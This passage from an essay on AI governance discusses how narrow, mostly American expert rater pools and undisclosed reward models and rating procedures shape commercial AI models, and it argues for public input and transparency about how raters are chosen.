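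Expert pools can be narrow. The writers came from a few American graduate programs, and the physicians who compared clinical AI tools were all American. An American physician may give advice that assumes American drug names, prices and rules, and a patient in Kenya could notice this more easily than another American physician could.

Outsiders usually can't check who shaped a commercial model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) reports that many leading reward models are not public and that current training methods, with few exceptions, give the public no meaningful role. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found that most major RLHF papers give no figures for agreement between raters in their methods sections. Without such figures, a reader can't tell whether "expert" labels reflect a profession's shared view or one side of a dispute within it.

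*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public should influence a system's objectives and design as well as supply data for it. Raters who choose between two answers have no say over which questions the developer asks or how it combines their choices. Coyne warns that a company could present its raters as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control through its instructions and screening. The company would then seem less responsible for the model's behavior than it is. Outsiders would need to know how the company chose its raters, whom it removed and why, and what it did when they disagreed to check such a claim.
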